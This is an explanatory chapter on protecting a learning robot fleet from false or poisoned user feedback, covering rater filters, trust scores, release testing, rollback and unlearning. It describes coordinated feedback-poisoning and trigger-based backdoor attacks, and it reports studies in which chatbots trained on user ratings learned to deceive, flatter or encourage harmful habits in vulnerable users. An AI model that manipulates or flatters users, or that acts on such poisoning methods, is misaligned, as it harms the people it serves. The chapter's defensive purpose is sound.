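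Much of the feedback in those adversarial conversations still seemed genuine. Paid raters approved 80.9% of the replies that people had liked, compared with 76.6% of the replies that got no feedback. In ordinary conversations the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. A like was therefore less informative in an adversarial conversation, but a robot company that ignored feedback from everyone who swore at its robot would still lose some honest labels.

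Researchers used the user filter from SafetyMix to clean 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then trained a model to predict whether a reply was good. Filtering raised the model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%, which removed only about 7% of its errors. Training on 22,928 labels from paid raters instead gave 88.8%, and combining them with the filtered public ratings gave 89.2%. The much smaller set of careful labels helped far more than filtering, although the comparison favours the paid labels because paid raters also supplied the test answers.

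Paid raters judged 94.4% of the finished chatbot's replies good, up from 85.3%. But Xu and colleagues also used the paid labels, extra safety data and three rounds of training, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the filter alone.

A small trial before the launch attracted far fewer adversarial conversations than the launch itself, which brought news stories and social media posts. Filter limits that suit a small trial may therefore not suit a well-known product.

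Signals that people give without pressing a button also need checking. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used the same conversations in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* and found that training a chatbot to prolong conversations could make it more controversial or unfriendly. Similarly, people might watch a robot for longer because it keeps dropping things, so longer watching may not mean they approve of its work.

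### Comparing a label with the robot's own records

*SAIL* (Short, Allevato and Thomaz, 2019) describes a robot in a public atrium at the University of Texas that moved a block into a bowl and poured it out again. Passers-by could press a green button for success or a red one for failure, with no researcher beside the robot to instruct them. They labelled 163 of the robot's 496 actions.

The robot recorded the effort in its joints, the state of its gripper, sound, and movement in the camera image. These records differed clearly between the actions people marked as successes and those they marked as failures. This suggests the labels were fairly consistent, but not necessarily correct, because the comparison used those same labels. If everyone had marked spilling the block as a success, the sensor model would have learned to classify it as one.

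It is better to check feedback against an independent fact. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz developed a filter called REPaIR for a robot that gets both feedback and a reliable reward. Their robot learned to grasp a cup. It had the cup if something stopped its gripper from closing completely, and had missed otherwise. The feedback came from a camera program that sometimes lost track of the cup when the robot's arm blocked the view.

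REPaIR looks up the best total reward the robot has ever earned in an episode that included the action in question. For positive feedback:

trust = (best reward with this action − lowest on record) / (highest on record − lowest on record)

For negative feedback, trust is 1 minus that figure. Suppose the recorded rewards run from −26 to 98, and the best episode with a certain movement earned 96. Praise for the movement then gets a trust of 0.98, and criticism gets 0.02. In the robot experiment, REPaIR kept feedback with a trust of at least 0.95, reversed feedback with a trust of 0, and discarded everything in between, so it would keep the praise and discard the criticism.

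In simulation, REPaIR usually matched or improved on methods that rely on a preset estimate of how far to trust the feedback, but it often made two of them perform worse when the feedback was perfect. On the real robot it had the best average score, but with only five runs of each method, the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.44). *Using Learning Curve Predictions to Learn from Incorrect Feedback* describes a later filter that evaluates feedback by how the robot's performance changes as it learns. In a study with people, this filter raised the share of correct feedback from 57.5% to only 65%.

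A reward for getting the cup doesn't account for whether the robot knocks somebody over on the way, so the company should check several facts separately. It should also allow for honest reasons a person's report might differ from a sensor's reading.

| What the user reports | Records to compare | An honest reason for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| The cup is on the shelf | Final camera pictures, and the arm's position when the gripper opened | Somebody moved the cup |
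| The robot picked up the plate | The gap between the gripper's fingers | The plate slipped out later |
| The robot didn't hit anything | Forces in the arm | The job requires contact, such as closing a drawer |
| The job failed | Final camera pictures | The cup is on the shelf, but too high for the user to reach |
| The robot needed stopping | Its speed and its distance from people | The danger was outside the camera's view |

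Staged scenes with truthful labels still pass these checks. To deal with this, the company can ask users only whether the job got done and use the robot's own records to decide whether it kept its distance. If the robot passed 35 centimetres from a person, the episode should not count as good, however many success marks it receives.

### How far to trust an automatic judge

Nobody can watch every recording from a large fleet, so companies may want a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about pictures, to judge whether each job succeeded. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 77%. None exceeded 60% on assembly work that depends on whether parts touch or fit together. When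 the pictures were unclear, the judges tended to call the attempt a success, so they could miss a failure that a user falsely reported as a success.

Four of the sources included force or sound recordings, but the judges received only pictures. A robot company could give its judge such recordings too, though Navasardyan and colleagues didn't test whether this helps.

Specialised training can help a judge assess a familiar type of robot. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports that its judge reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new recordings from a type of robot it had trained on, but 78.2% on recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots. A person labelling 200 videos from hobbyists and other outside users couldn't clearly call 65 of them a success or a failure, so a judge also needs to be able to answer "unclear".

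Suppose 20 of 1,000 labels are false and the judge is right 78.2% of the time about both successes and failures. It will dispute about 16 of the false labels and 214 of the true ones. These disputes can help staff choose which recordings to watch, but they are weak evidence that a user lied.

A judge can harm training by passing failures or by marking down successes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a Google robotics model that gave full marks to a robot still holding an object above the towel where it belonged, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened a drawer correctly. In a small test, *VLAW* (2026) reduced false successes by accepting a "yes" only when the judge gave it a probability above 80%. A company can use a similar rule for risky situations, though it will also reject some true successes.

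### Episodes with known answers

A company can also test users by mixing a few recorded episodes whose outcomes staff already know into what they label. Ju and colleagues did this with their paid raters, adding one conversation with a known answer to each assignment and discarding all the work of anyone who got it wrong.

Half of the test episodes should be failures, or someone who always taps "success" will do well. If each user sees ten episodes and needs eight correct answers, someone who taps at random passes about 5% of the time, and someone who judges each episode correctly 95% of the time passes about 99% of the time. Staff should choose only episodes with clear outcomes and spread them over several weeks, so that nobody has to take a test before reporting a problem.

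Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that known-answer questions don't suit ordinary chatbot use, because the company doesn't control what people ask. They suggest occasionally showing a user two answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker one. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, then:

chance that this user prefers it = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

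η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.9, someone who picks the stronger model 45 times out of 50 has an estimated η of 1, and someone who picks it 27 times has an estimated η of 0.1.

In tests with simulated users, training on feedback from the most attentive 80% produced better chatbots than training on everyone's feedback. In one comparison, the trained model beat the original 64% of the time with this filter and 58% without it. The filter made no difference when the two answers being compared came from the same model, since attentive people then had no reason to prefer either. To filter its own users, a robot company could use recordings of an old policy and a new one doing the same job, without running the worse policy in anyone's home.

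Both methods are better at finding careless people than malicious ones. Cai and Li's formula does not account for someone who deliberately picks the worse answer, and a troll who spots a test can answer it honestly. The doorway group would have no reason to lie about dishwashing, so the test episodes need to include people in doorways and look like ordinary episodes.

### Agreement between strangers, and suspicious agreement

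Comparing people's judgments works when several people judge the same thing independently. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political posts on Reddit, had eight paid workers label each post and flagged any worker who agreed with the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time. Some of the flagged workers had been labelling posts without reading them, although their approval ratings made them look reliable.

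That limit wouldn't work for a yes-or-no outcome label, because someone tapping at random may agree with the majority about half the time. Agreement below 25% would more likely mean the person had confused the buttons or was answering backwards on purpose. Households also rarely see one another's robots working, so the company would need to show several people the same recording, preferably one made by staff so that users don't have to share video of their homes.

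Too much agreement can also be suspicious. Honest users produce about 40 doorway episodes a day. If people meet in doorways independently, the daily count should usually fall between about 27 and 53. The group raises it to 140, which staff should notice the same day if they count doorway episodes separately.

A group willing to work slowly could stage only ten episodes a day. The daily total of about 50 would look normal, but the 30-day total would be about 1,500 instead of the 1,200 or so that staff expected. Chance should rarely move a monthly total by more than about 70, so the company should look for slow increases as well as sudden bursts.

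Individual accounts can stand out too. If 280 honest doorway episodes a week were spread randomly among 10,000 users, only about four users would contribute two or more. If ten accounts contribute 70 each and never disagree about a label, somebody should watch the recordings. The suspicion would be stronger if those accounts joined in the same week, used the same few robots or staged scenes with the same props.

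Honest feedback isn't spread randomly across homes. A family with a narrow hallway may run into the same situation every morning, and carers from one agency may all label it the way their employer taught them. A burst of complaints can also mean that the latest update made the robots worse, in which case those complaints are the most useful feedback the company has. Staff should hold a burst back from training while they find out whether the complaints are genuine.

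### Trust scores and people who earn them in order to cheat

A company can combine the results of these checks into a score for each user. *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) gives every trainer a trust score between 0 and 1, keeps track of how uncertain the score is, and updates it after each piece of feedback. A simple score with these features is:

trust = (labels that proved right + 1) / (labels checked + 2)

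A newcomer's score starts at 0.5. Two correct labels out of two raise it to 0.75, and 98 out of 98 raise it to 0.99. How the company decides that a label is correct matters more than the formula. If it checked doorway labels against the majority, all of the group's labels would count as correct, so the company should count only labels that staff or reliable sensors have checked.

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, showed that a program can estimate its trainers' reliability while it learns. They tested this in a small Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers, whose accuracy ranged from 20% to 90%. The program estimated each trainer's accuracy and learned faster than it did without feedback. A trainer who was wrong 80% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because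 the program could reverse the wrong feedback.

Reversing an unreliable user's answers is risky because a troll could exploit it. They could answer backwards until the program began reversing their labels, then mark a failure each time the robot squeezed past a person, which the program would count as a success. It's safer to reduce an unreliable user's weight towards zero, but never below it.

As with earned influence, a good record on harmless jobs shouldn't count toward trust on dangerous ones. After 1,000 correct labels for dishwashing and 70 lies about doorways, an attacker's overall score would still be 0.93, even if staff caught every lie. A separate score for doorways would be 0.01. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that future work estimate reliability separately for groups of situations, because a trainer may be unreliable only in some of them.

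Separate scores require more checked labels, and most honest users will have no checked labels for a rare situation. Every user should therefore start with little influence in situations where someone could get hurt. Recent labels should also count more toward a score, since a trusted user may sell an account or lose control of it.

### 575 suspects

If malicious users are rare, even a fairly good detector will flag mostly honest users. Suppose 1% of a fleet's 10,000 users are malicious, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of honest users. It will flag 80 malicious users and 495 honest ones.

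| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 80 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 575 |

Only 80 of the 575 flagged users are guilty, or 14%. In general:

guilty share of flagged users = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of users who are malicious, c is the share of malicious users the detector catches, and f is the share of honest users it wrongly flags. If the ten people in the doorway were the only attackers, the detector would catch eight of them but flag about 508 users in total, so fewer than 2% of flagged users would be malicious.

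Banning all 575 users would punish 495 customers who had done nothing wrong. If the company only left the 575 users' feedback out of shared training, it would lose 5% of the honest users' feedback, but the malicious share of the users whose feedback remained would fall from 1% to 0.2%. The detector is therefore good enough for filtering training data, but far too unreliable to be grounds for punishing users.

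A sensible response becomes stricter only as the evidence improves:

1. The company automatically lowers the weight of a flagged user's feedback in shared training. The household can still teach its own robot within the fixed limits.
2. A member of staff watches some of the recordings, starting with situations in which someone could get hurt. At ten minutes a user, 575 reviews take about 96 hours.
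3. The company tells the user what looks wrong and asks for an explanation. Somebody who didn't carry out the first review handles any appeal.
4. If there is good evidence of deliberate deception, the company bans the user from shared teaching. The robot keeps working.

Telling people exactly which rule they broke would help attackers evade it next time. The company can instead tell users which episodes it is worried about, which gives an honest user enough information to explain them. The explanation may be simple, such as a visiting nephew pressing the red button for fun.

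A second check with the same accuracy would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's. It would leave 64 guilty users and about 25 honest ones, so 72% of the remaining suspects would be guilty. In practice the mistakes overlap, because a household with unusual needs can look odd to both checks.

### Honest feedback that looks wrong

A woman who uses a wheelchair might correctly mark a robot's episodes as failures because it keeps putting her cups on a shelf she can't reach. All three checks would still count against her, because the cameras would show each cup on the shelf, other households would label the same movement a success, and her trust score would fall.

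Other disabled users could have similar problems. Someone with a tremor may press the wrong button, someone with low vision may not see where the cup ended up, and someone who falls easily may stop the robot much more often than other people. Speech recognition may also mistranscribe what a person with a speech impairment says and record a correction they never gave.

The overall false alarm rate can hide this problem. Suppose 300 of the 9,900 honest users have needs like these and the detector flags 30% of them, or 90 people. If it flags 4.2% of the other honest users, the overall rate is still only about 5%. The company should measure the rate separately with disabled volunteers, rather than guess from recordings who is disabled.

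Filtering out raters can also change what the data appear to show about people's values, and therefore what a model learns about harm. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from data used to train chatbots, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. Some of those changes may have been improvements, since they argue that many ratings don't express a real preference.

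Some developers have deliberately filtered out very few raters. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic didn't select raters by how well they agreed with others in its 2022 work on training chatbots. It banned only a few who gave very poor data, hoping that diverse opinions would make up for less checking. That was reasonable for paid raters, but a robot fleet open to feedback from the public needs more protection against deliberate lies.

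A better feedback form can prevent many false alarms. If the woman in the wheelchair can choose "I can't reach it" after marking a failure, her label no longer contradicts the camera footage. Larger buttons, spoken questions and a way to undo a mistaken tap would also help. Yamagata and colleagues add that a low reliability score may mean the developers defined the task incorrectly. In this case, the company told the robot to put cups on a shelf, but should have specified a place where their owner could reach them.

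## Testing updates before release and undoing bad ones

Caps and filters will miss some false feedback, and honest feedback can also teach bad habits, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for being too flattering. A company therefore has to test each retrained policy before releasing it, and be able to undo the release if the tests miss a problem.

### From a frozen candidate to the whole fleet

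A careful release could go like this:

1. Staff freeze the candidate, so that training can no longer change it, and record the data, code and earlier version it came from.
2. They compare its movements with those of the last trusted version on the same recordings.
3. They run scripted safety scenes on real robots, concentrating on situations where a few accounts supplied much of the feedback.
4. Paid testers try to mislead a separate test fleet that learns in the same way. The company can repeat this whenever it changes a feedback channel or the training method, instead of for every update.
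5. The company sends the candidate to a few robots, then to more, and waits at each stage.
6. Staff compare those robots with similar ones that still run the old version.
7. If the new version does something dangerous, the company restores the old one and pauses training until it knows why.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar order and advises companies to test their monitoring and rollback before a full release. Otherwise, a company might discover during an emergency that a third of its robots can't load the old version.

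For the second step, staff can give both versions the same camera recordings and measure how far apart their movements are. Many policies include some randomness, so staff should also run the old version twice on each recording and calculate:

change = average difference between versions ÷ average difference between repeat runs of the old version

Suppose the hand's final position differs by 6 centimetres between the two versions and by 2 centimetres between repeat runs of the same version. The change is 6 divided by 2, or 3. A value near 1 would mean the update made no more difference than chance. Staff can review the situations with the largest values first.

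In what engineers call *shadow mode*, the new version runs alongside the old one without controlling the robot. This shows only what the new version would do next, because the rest of the recording follows the old version's movements. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) points out that a robot has only one body, so it can't be split between two versions the way a website's visitors can, and the shadow version needs a simulator to act in.

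### A good average can hide a bad habit

In the doorway example, someone stands in the way in 0.2% of episodes, and honest users approve 90% of the time when the robot waits and 20% of the time when it squeezes past. If a policy switched from always waiting to always squeezing past, the fleet's overall success rate would drop by only 0.14 percentage points (0.7 × 0.2%). The new policy would almost certainly pass a release test based on that average.

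In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how well a test of this kind works on a simulated two-armed robot. In each of four training runs, they replaced three new versions with damaged ones, made by adding random noise to the policy's parameters. Their release gate compared each candidate with the current version over 30 episodes and rejected any candidate whose average reward was more than 10% lower.

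The gate stopped all 12 damaged versions, but the researchers had made the damage large enough for this to be nearly certain. It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged candidates, some of which may actually have been worse. The damage was random noise, which tends to make a robot worse at everything, while poisoned feedback may change a single habit. Stopping all 12 is therefore weak evidence that the gate would stop an update poisoned by the doorway group.

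A gate like this also permits slow decline, because it compares each candidate only with the version before it. Five updates in a row that each reduce the reward by 10% would leave 59% of the original. Staff should also compare every candidate with a fixed older version they trust.

Success rates also don't show whether a robot finished a job safely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks simulated robots for problems such as pressing too hard, knocking other objects or nearly dropping what they hold. Fifteen policies succeeded at more than 90% of their tabletop tasks on average, yet 18% to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. In kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful episodes broke at least one safety rule. Nobody had poisoned these policies, so a company needs a separate safety score even if it trusts all of its users.

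A backdoor may not lower a robot's normal score. In *AttackVLA* (2025), a set of tests for vision-language-action models, three kinds of backdoor worked while the robots performed as usual on ordinary inputs. One used a red mug as its cue. The small Lego-moving arm described earlier also showed no clear drop on ordinary instructions after three bad demonstrations had made it fail on cue.

*Physical AI* (2026) warns that a better fleet average can hide worse results on one version of a gripper. Staff should therefore break the results down by hardware as well as by situation.

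### Bad behaviour that only some users see

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how a model can learn to treat a small group badly without any attacker planning it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that already had safety training, and trained it on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The 128,000 opening situations covered therapy-style conversations, bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics. In each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad, then trained the chatbot on both.

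When every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, the chatbot learned to give them within a few rounds. The more realistic test used the therapy conversations and made only 2% of users easy to exploit. These users approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit such as gambling or drug use, and their background notes hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other 98% seemed independent and rewarded better advice. After training, the chatbot encouraged the harmful habits of the vulnerable 2% and behaved appropriately with the vast majority of the others.

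Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original. The two remedies were disappointing as well:

- The researchers mixed in safety training examples, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the chatbot's test scores.
- They had another model veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of making them.

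No real users took part, and the background notes made the vulnerable people easier to recognise than they might be in real life, although the pattern also appeared when the notes didn't call them gullible. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), real users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, tended to give favourable ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. They rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated better answers.

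The more recent *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that the harm can also spread to everyone. Simulated users again supplied the reward, and some of them privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%, then showed each trained chatbot 1,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes. In half of the posts, other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault.

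For every extra 10 percentage points of approval-seekers in training, the chatbot told people at fault that they had done nothing wrong 3 to 4 percentage points more often. With no approval-seekers, training did not change this rate. Asking the chatbot to be honest did not measurably protect against the effect. But when the users' wishes were visible during training, the chatbot mostly adapted to each person, and almost always sided with those who asked for approval. Standard tests of flattery and empathy did not detect the change.

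Together, the experiments suggest that the chance of catching the habit in testing depends on whether the policy can recognise the people who gave the unusual feedback. If it can't, the habit may appear in any home, and a trial on randomly chosen robots has some chance of finding it. Otherwise, testers have to reproduce the conditions that trigger the habit. A robot's cameras pick up many clues to whose home it is in, such as the furniture, so a test in the company's own kitchen could miss a habit that appears only in certain homes. If 20 of the fleet's 1,000 households would get the bad behaviour, a trial on 20 randomly chosen robots has about a two in three chance of including none of them.

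### Writing the scripted scenes

Staff can use the training records to decide which test scenes to write. They list the situations in which somebody could get hurt and rank first those where a few accounts or robots supplied the most feedback. If the recordings from those accounts often contain a red umbrella, staff run the doorway scene with a red umbrella, with a blue one and with none. They should also copy the layout of the homes the feedback came from, with the owners' permission or in a simulator.

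Staff need to repeat each test scene enough times to catch a bad habit that appears only occasionally. If the robot does nothing wrong in n trials, they can be 95% confident that its true rate of bad behaviour is below roughly 3/n. Thirty clean trials therefore rule out rates above about 10%, and 300 rule out rates above about 1%. At two minutes per trial, including the time to reset the scene, 300 trials take one robot ten hours. Testing twenty scenes this way would take ten robots 20 hours.

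Staff also have to check that the robot finishes the job, because a robot can avoid hitting people by not moving at all. Qin and colleagues first tested a runtime check they had built by counting safety violations but not completed tasks. The check cut violations by 98% to 100% on five of six simulated tasks, but largely by cancelling the robot's whole movement on at least 75% of steps, because they had placed a forbidden zone over the area where the arm needed to work.

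Testing many scenes produces false alarms. If each of 20 scenes has a 5% chance of rejecting a good policy, there is a 64% chance that at least one will reject it. Staff can repeat a borderline scene with more trials, but they should choose the number in advance rather than keep going until the robot passes. A clear case of a robot pushing somebody should stop the release immediately.

### Paying people to mislead a test fleet

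Scripted scenes test one policy, not how easily users could spoil the next one. To test that, a company can run a small fleet with a copy of the real training system and hire people to attack it. The testers get the same app, buttons and controls as customers, a fixed number of accounts, and a goal such as "make the robots squeeze past people". Staff who operate the defences shouldn't know which accounts belong to the testers.

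The company should set up a second test fleet that receives only honest feedback, because ordinary retraining may also change how robots behave in doorways. It can try the attack with 10, 100 and 1,000 staged episodes and record how much that behavior changes, whether any filter flags the accounts, and how long staff take to notice and repair the damage. Testers can use a padded dummy as the person in the doorway. Afterwards, the company must keep the false episodes out of the real training data.

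Nobody appears to have published a trial like this on a robot fleet, so a company has no outside figure to compare its results with. It can still test whether a new cap or filter makes the same attack harder.

### Thirty-eight days for thirty doorways

Sending an update to a few robots first limits the number of people it can harm, but it's a poor way to find rare problems. A fleet of 1,000 robots encounters people standing in doorways about 40 times a day. If 2% of the robots get the update, those 20 robots have only 0.8 such encounters a day, so they take about 38 days to reach 30.

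| Robots with the update | Days until 30 doorway encounters | Days until 30 encounters with a situation that makes up 0.01% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38 | 750 |
| 100 | 8 | 150 |
| 500 | 1.5 | 30 |
| 1,000 | Less than 1 | 15 |

Even after 38 days in which no robot squeezed past anyone, the new policy could still do so almost one time in ten. Ten robots can run 300 scripted doorway trials in an hour, so staff should test for rare dangers before the rollout and use the rollout to find problems they didn't anticipate, such as a type of floor the robot handles poorly.

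For a fair test, staff should also compare the updated robots with similar ones running the old version in the same weeks. If the trial starts in the school holidays, for example, robots will meet more children than they did the month before. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), which studies models that operators retrain as conditions change, notes that researchers have given little formal attention to releasing such models in stages. The conditions may keep changing during the trial, and the same change may already have corrupted the new version.

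Customers' ratings can help with this comparison but shouldn't decide it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which improved chatbots already in public use, found that predicted thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as a direct training target, partly because people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and goodbyes are common. It used the predictions only as an extra score for ranking possible answers.

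An automatic alarm based on average performance can also miss damaged versions or catch them only after release. In another part of their experiment, Qin and colleagues released every version and restored the previous one if reward fell more than 15% below its recent level. This caught 9 of the 12 damaged versions with no false alarms, but it missed all three damaged versions in one of the four runs, where reward fell by only 6% to 13%. The robot also had to run each damaged version before the alarm could go off.

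For robots that work near people, a company should decide which events are serious enough to stop a rollout after one occurrence. For example, it could stop the rollout immediately if a robot pushes a person. Staff could also count how often the runtime check slows a movement near somebody, since a rise may reveal unsafe behavior before anyone gets hurt.

### Fleets that update every few minutes

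A release process that takes days doesn't fit a fleet like the one in *Learning while Deploying*, which sends a new policy to all 16 robots after every 50 training steps. Wang and colleagues argue that collecting data, retraining and then releasing is too slow when conditions change. Their live stage raised the average score on long tasks such as making tea from 0.79 to 0.91.

The company can keep most of that speed by training policies more often than it releases them to customers. Robots in its own buildings, with trained staff beside them, can load a new policy every few minutes, while customers get one tested version a week. The customers' robots would then collect recordings with a slightly older policy. This may do little harm to training, because the method can learn from older recordings, but Wang and colleagues didn't test weekly releases.

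Another option is to send out quick updates only for harmless jobs such as folding towels. But if every job uses the same network, training on towels could also change what the robot does in a doorway. The company would need a separate adapter for towels and software that switches the adapter off for every other job.

A company that discovers a danger can respond without relying on fast learning. Its engineers can lower the robots' fixed speed limit near people the same day, then take as long as they need to retrain.

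### Restoring an old version

A robot needs more than the trained numbers to run a policy. *Physical AI* recommends a release record that also covers how the software prepares camera images, the units it uses for movements, the motor controllers' settings and each robot's own calibration. If engineers restore old numbers but keep the new movement units, a small correction could become a large swing of the arm. After restoring a compatible set of these components, staff should check the calibration and put the robot through a physical test before it goes back to work.

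The training system needs restoring too. In *Learning while Deploying*, the robots receive only the policy, while the value networks, which estimate how good each movement is, stay on the central computer. If engineers restored the policy on the robots but left the value networks and stored episodes unchanged, the next broadcast could bring the bad habit back. They should first stop the broadcasts, then restore the policy and value networks to versions from the same date and isolate the suspect episodes. Household adapters also have to match the restored version.

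The previous version may already have the habit, especially if the attackers worked slowly. Staff can run the relevant scripted scene on older versions to find out when the habit began. With 64 saved versions, they can test one near the middle, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat, which takes about six rounds. If the habit came and went instead of staying once it appeared, they have to test more versions.

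An old version can also perform worse than staff remember, because homes and robots may have changed since the company trained it. Sometimes the safest choice is to restore it with lower speed limits, or to turn off one of the robot's jobs until a repaired version is ready.

### Removing what the bad feedback taught

Next, the company has to find the data behind the habit. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a record-keeping system that makes this easier. The system locks the list of episodes before each training run. Afterwards, it links the finished policy to that list, to the policy it came from, and to the reasons for admitting each episode. Staff can then trace a bad policy back to the accounts and robots that supplied its data.

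The same project shows why a company needs these records even if it reviews every episode. AI programs reviewed 500 robot recordings and decided which to use for training. Experts had rejected 194 of the recordings, but the full system admitted about four of those (2.1%). A simpler method that showed the videos directly to a vision-language model admitted about 31 (16%). The rejected recordings weren't deliberate attacks, and skilled attackers would try to make theirs look acceptable.

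If the records don't identify a culprit, engineers can use *influence functions*, which estimate how much a model's output would change if one training example were given less weight or removed. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses them to trace bad behaviour back to poisoned training data. For a robot, engineers could estimate which episodes made one squeeze in a doorway more likely. Staff should watch those episodes before blaming anyone, because the estimate may be wrong.

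The most reliable repair is to retrain from a version that predates the bad data, leaving that data out. But as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*, this works only if the company finds enough of the bad data. Any poisoned examples that remain can teach the new model the same behavior.

In a week without caps, the doorway group stages 700 episodes and honest users supply 280. If the company finds and deletes 600 of the group's episodes, the group's situation share falls from 71% to 26%, which may be low enough for the honest feedback to determine the robot's behavior. But if the group always carried a red umbrella, the 100 remaining episodes would still be the only ones with an umbrella. Staff should therefore add their own correct demonstrations of the scene as well as deleting episodes.

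Retraining a large policy is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the effect of particular examples from a finished model. They call this *machine unlearning*. Ideally, the result would match a model that had never seen the examples, but current methods don't reliably achieve that:

- *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on image classifiers and found that success varied greatly with the type of poisoning and how the attackers did it. When the number of wrongly labelled examples rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer preserve the model's ordinary accuracy.
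- Schoepf and Foster's method works when the company has identified only part of the poison. It reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% with an earlier method to 1.41%, but it still had a cost.
- *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that users can choose their data so that removing it later takes much longer. An attacker could teach a bad habit and then use deletion requests to tie up the company's computers.

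No published study appears to have tested unlearning on a robot policy. A company could use unlearning as a temporary repair if the resulting policy passes the same scripted scenes as any other candidate, but it should plan to retrain properly.

Deleted episodes can also affect training again. A backup or second training store may still contain them, and a world model that used them to generate practice episodes may still reproduce what they taught. The company should keep a list of the blocked episodes and everything made from them, and check each new training set against it. It should also look for new episodes that resemble the blocked ones, because the same people may stage the scene again. The company then keeps the scene that exposed the habit as a permanent release test.

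### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act addresses both feedback loops and poisoned data, although some of the duties don't apply yet. Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data. The security duty concerns "unauthorised third parties", so it's less clear how it applies to a customer who misuses the company's own feedback button.

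An amendment postponing these duties took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For AI in products covered by European safety laws, the general date is 2 August 2028. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) lists machinery as a special case, so a robot maker should check the amended law before relying on either date.

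From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires a learning machine to stay within its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the way the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve. An independent body must assess any self-evolving machine-learning system that performs a safety function, which gives companies a practical reason to keep the emergency stop and speed limits out of the learned policy.

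Two international standards can help staff write the scripted scenes. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. Both address hazards such as collisions, crushing and failed stops. Neither provides a ready-made test of whether customers can teach a robot a dangerous habit, so meeting these standards doesn't show that a robot is protected against it.

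### No shared test for poisoning and recovery

Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey of attacks on robots found no reusable test for attacks that work through feedback. Researchers demonstrate these attacks in separate papers, each with its own set-up, so nobody can reliably compare defences. The survey lists two missing measurements in particular: how well a system resists feedback poisoning and how long it takes to recover.

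Liu and colleagues recommend that researchers keep testing after an attack ends, to see whether the bad data still affect the robot, and report how long detection and recovery took. A shared test would also need to set the number of attackers, how many episodes each may stage, and the amount of honest feedback about the same situation. Otherwise a defence could look good because its designers tested it against a weak attack.

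The two times can be turned into a number that means something to the people near the robots:

encounters with the bad policy = encounters per day × (days to detect it + days to recover)

Suppose a company takes a week to notice the doorway habit and a day to restore the old version. People will encounter the habit about 320 times if the update went to all 1,000 robots, but only about six times if it went to 20 and the company notices just as quickly. The company may take longer to notice with so few encounters, so it has to run the scripted scenes before even the small release.
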